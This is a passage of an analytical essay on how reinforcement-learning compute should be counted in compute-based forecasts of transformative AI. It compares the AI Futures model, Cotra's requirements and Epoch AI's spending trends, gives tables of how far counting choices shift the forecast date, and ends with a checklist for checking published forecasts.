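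These delays assume that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress, so the model excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up software research without extra chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth then slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. The shape of F matters more, because the within-family data curved slightly downward, and including that curve increased the delay for a one-week time horizon from two years to seven.

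For RL, the weak point is the constant c. If a company shifts compute from experiments or pretraining to RL, the total doesn't change but the models might. If they do, a forecaster would see a gap between the predicted and measured time horizons that grows as the mix changes.

### How the AI Futures model treats RL compute

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) is close to this last approach, but uses effective compute. It forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI system that could replace a company's whole coding staff. The post introducing it gives no separate weight for RL compute.

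According to a reader's summary in the comments, effective compute in the model is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. One of the developers replied with corrections on other points but did not correct this one. The model divides a company's compute in fixed shares between training, experiments and running automated coders. On this description, RL compute is part of training compute, and a FLOP of it counts the same as a FLOP of pretraining. If a FLOP of RL improves a model more than a FLOP of pretraining would, the extra gain is counted as software efficiency.

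The model gets its compute requirement from METR's data instead of from the brain. According to another comment by a developer, it first reconstructs how effective compute grew over time, which turns the trend in time horizon by release date into a trend by effective compute. It then extends that trend to the time horizon the developers think an Automated Coder would need, and takes the effective compute at that point as the requirement.

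A constant weight on RL compute changes the forecast date only if RL's share of training compute changes. If RL had always been a third of training compute, counting it at triple weight would multiply past compute, future compute and the requirement by the same factor, leaving the date the same. But if RL made effective compute grow faster in 2024 and 2025 than the model assumes, the fitted trend gives too much time horizon for each unit of effective compute, so the requirement is too low and the date too early.

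Eli Lifland, one of the developers, uses his judgement to allow for some of this. A commenter objected that recent progress might come from methods that started with very little spending and couldn't keep growing as fast. The reply was that uncertainty about the current doubling time covers this, and that the central value of 5.5 months is already slower than the latest trend. Lifland also moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because the model doesn't include a possible shortage of data. A shortage of good RL problems would be one kind of data shortage.

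### Forecasts from spending already include RL

Many supply forecasts, like Cotra's, multiply what a developer will spend on training by the FLOP a dollar buys. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a regularly updated dashboard, puts annual growth at 3.5-fold for training costs and 1.49-fold for chip performance per dollar. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold annual growth in training compute, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measures for frontier language models.

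A dollar of chip time buys the same hardware whether the developer uses it for pretraining or RL, so a supply forecast based on spending already counts RL compute equally with pretraining compute. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, also does this because it derives compute from investment and hardware progress. A forecaster who adds an RL budget to such a supply counts RL twice. If RL takes half of training compute and supply grows fivefold a year, the double counting would bring the date forward by about three months.

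A spending forecast can be too high because chips often do fewer FLOP per hour in RL than in pretraining. If RL takes half the chip time and the chips run at a quarter of their pretraining speed, the developer gets only 62.5 percent of the forecast FLOP. This delays the date by about three and a half months.

RL also requires spending on training environments, which adds no FLOP. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), an essay on the limits of this kind of training, suggests that a developer could reasonably spend about as much on an environment as on the compute to train in it. Suppose a developer spends 100 units on pretraining compute, 50 on RL compute and 50 on environments. A forecaster who converts all 200 into FLOP overstates the compute supply by a third, which shifts the date by about two months.

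Forecasts that divide a company's compute by use need more care. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company will spend about 20 percent of its compute on training runs, another 20 percent on generating synthetic training data, and 35 percent on experiments. Rollouts could reasonably go under either training or data generation. A forecaster who took only the training share might leave most of them out, and one who took both shares would count twice as much compute.

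### What the choices do to the date

If supply grows by a factor of g each year, multiplying today's supply by m brings the date forward by log m / log g years. Counting an RL budget equal to the pretraining budget doubles the total, and counting an RL budget ten times as large as pretraining multiplies it by eleven. The table compares the resulting shifts in the date with the time supply takes to grow from Cotra's short-horizon requirement of 10³¹ FLOP to her long-horizon requirement of 10³⁸.

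| Annual growth | Basis | RL equal to pretraining | RL ten times pretraining | 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55-fold | Lifland's forecast for compute after a slowdown | 1.6 years | 5.5 years | 37 years |
| 2.5-fold | Growth in the computing power of AI chips sold | 0.76 years | 2.6 years | 18 years |
| 4.5-fold | Lifland's forecast for compute, 2025–27 | 0.46 years | 1.6 years | 10.7 years |
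| 5-fold | Epoch AI's current trend in training compute | 0.43 years | 1.5 years | 10.0 years |
| 10.7-fold | Effective compute, from Astral Codex Ten | 0.29 years | 1.0 years | 6.8 years |
| 28-fold | Effective compute, from Lifland's inputs | 0.21 years | 0.7 years | 4.8 years |

Lifland's figures come from *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), notes for updating an earlier forecast. He estimated that software efficiency grows 6.3-fold a year, and multiplying that by 4.5 gives 28-fold. The 6.3 includes a rough upward adjustment for innovations that help more at larger scale, and he was very unsure about it. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses about tenfold a year for effective compute, close to the older 10.7. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* equates a fourfold gain in effective compute with about half a year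 of progress, which implies 16-fold a year.

At every growth rate, the date depends far more on the compute requirement than on whether RL compute is counted. Leaving out an RL budget equal to the pretraining budget changes the date by less than 5 percent of the gap between Cotra's short and long cases, and leaving out one ten times the pretraining budget changes it by about 15 percent.

The same mistake shifts the date further when growth slows. Lifland expected compute growth to fall from 4.5-fold to 1.55-fold a year between 2028 and 2031. His reasons included that developers will stop making training runs longer and that RL is harder to scale up. Longer runs account for much of past growth. In a breakdown by Epoch AI, training time grew about 1.5-fold a year, the number of chips 1.7-fold and the speed of each chip 1.4-fold. Growth in the number and speed of chips alone gives only 2.4-fold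 a year. A forecaster who puts transformative AI in the 2030s should therefore calculate the correction using the growth rate expected then, which may be much lower than today's.

The table below compares the rules for the developer with 100 units of pretraining compute, first with 50 units of RL compute and then with 1,000. It measures each total against the 100 pretraining units alone and assumes that supply grows fivefold a year.

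| Rule | Total with 50 units of RL | Date moves forward | Total with 1,000 units of RL | Date moves forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only, tenfold efficiency gain | 1,000 | 1.4 years | 1,000 | 1.4 years |
| Plain sum | 150 | 0.25 years | 1,100 | 1.5 years |
| Fixed rate of 10 | 600 | 1.1 years | 10,100 | 2.9 years |
| Falling rate, b/a = 1/3, from 1 unit | 370 | 0.8 years | 1,000 | 1.4 years |

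These totals can be compared with a requirement only if it states how much pretraining alone would be enough. Cotra's requirement already covers long-horizon training, so it should be compared with the plain sum. The table has no row for fitting capability to total compute, because that method produces a date without this kind of total.

With 50 units of RL compute, the highest and lowest totals give dates about 14 months apart. With 1,000 units, three of the rules give nearly the same date, though this is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. The fixed rate gives a date almost a year and a half earlier. The slope matters as much as the rule. If the slope b/a were one instead of one third, the falling rate would move the date forward by 2.4 years with 50 units of RL compute and by 4.3 years with 1,000.

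Measuring compute supply and the compute requirement on different bases can shift the date as much as the choice of rule does. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training uses a tenth of total research compute. On that assumption, a forecaster who compared the whole research budget with the requirement for a single training run would overestimate supply tenfold and put the date 1.4 years too early.

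### Trends from the years when RL grew from almost nothing

Miscounting RL compute shifts the projected date by a fixed amount. Extrapolating a trend from the years when RL compute was catching up with pretraining is worse, because the error grows with the length of the forecast.

Suppose the developer had 4 units of pretraining compute and 0.05 units of RL compute two years ago, and now has 100 and 50. Pretraining compute grew 25-fold, or fivefold a year, and RL compute grew 1,000-fold. If b/a is one third, the RL growth is equivalent to a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute, because 10 is the cube root of 1,000. The developer's total progress was then equivalent to a 250-fold increase in pretraining compute, or 15.8-fold a year.

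RL compute can't keep growing at that pace once it is a large share of the total. If both budgets now grow fivefold a year, progress slows to 5^(4/3), or 8.5-fold, a year. The next 10,000-fold gain then takes 4.3 years instead of the 3.3 expected from the old trend, and the next millionfold gain takes 6.4 years instead of 5.0.

Fitting progress to total compute instead of the calendar reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The developer's total grew 37-fold over the two years, and this unusually fast growth accounts for part of the unusually fast progress. A forecaster who used that relationship and assumed fivefold growth would expect the 10,000-fold gain in 3.7 years, about seven months too early.

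For example, METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but according to the AI Futures post, it has recently doubled about every four months.

| Increase in time horizon | At a 4-month doubling time | At a 7-month doubling time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.1 years | 1.9 years | 0.8 years |
| 100-fold | 2.2 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1,000-fold | 3.3 years | 5.8 years | 2.5 years |

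If the faster pace came from RL catching up and lasted only one year, it would put the trend nine months ahead, and progress would then return to the old rate. Assuming that the four-month doubling will continue is a much stronger claim.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the AI Futures developers, leaned towards the temporary explanation in December 2025. He thought companies had scaled up RL quickly since 2024 and wouldn't be able to continue at that pace once it made up most of their training compute. With his other settings unchanged, the model forecast an Automated Coder in 2034 with a plain exponential trend and in 2030 with the four-month doubling time. The choice of trend moved his date by four years, more than any counting rule does in the example with 50 units of RL compute.

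*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* makes the good counterargument that steady trends in AI have always depended on a series of advances, each of which looked exceptional to the people working on it. RL may be the latest of these, and another may take over when its gains slow. The essay accepts that reasoning models probably sped up progress somewhat relative to the trend in 2025, but doesn't describe this as a major break.

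The record since then gives this argument some support. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. If the faster pace had come only from a short catch-up in RL compute, the rise would probably have begun to slow by now. But nobody outside the companies knows how large their RL budgets are, and some may still have room to grow. Until that is clearer, a forecaster should calculate the date with both the recent and the longer trend.

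### Checklist for a published forecast

- **Requirement.** Find out whether it covers all training or only pretraining. If it includes a horizon term like Cotra's, add RL compute at par and don't discount it for sparse feedback.
- **Supply.** If it comes from spending and chip prices, RL compute is already in it. If it comes from a list of past models, check whether their totals include RL.
- **Scope.** Make sure both sides refer to the same thing, such as one training run or a company's whole research budget.
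- **Software progress.** See whether the estimate compares reasoning models with older ones. If it does, it already contains gains from RL, and a further weight on RL compute would count them again.
- **Exchange rate.** Look for the RL share at which someone measured it. A rate from 2024 says little about a developer whose two budgets are now equal.
- **Trend.** Check which years the forecaster used, and recalculate the date without the period after September 2024.
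- **Growth.** Work out the effect of any correction at the growth rate expected near the forecast date, then compare it with the uncertainty in the requirement.
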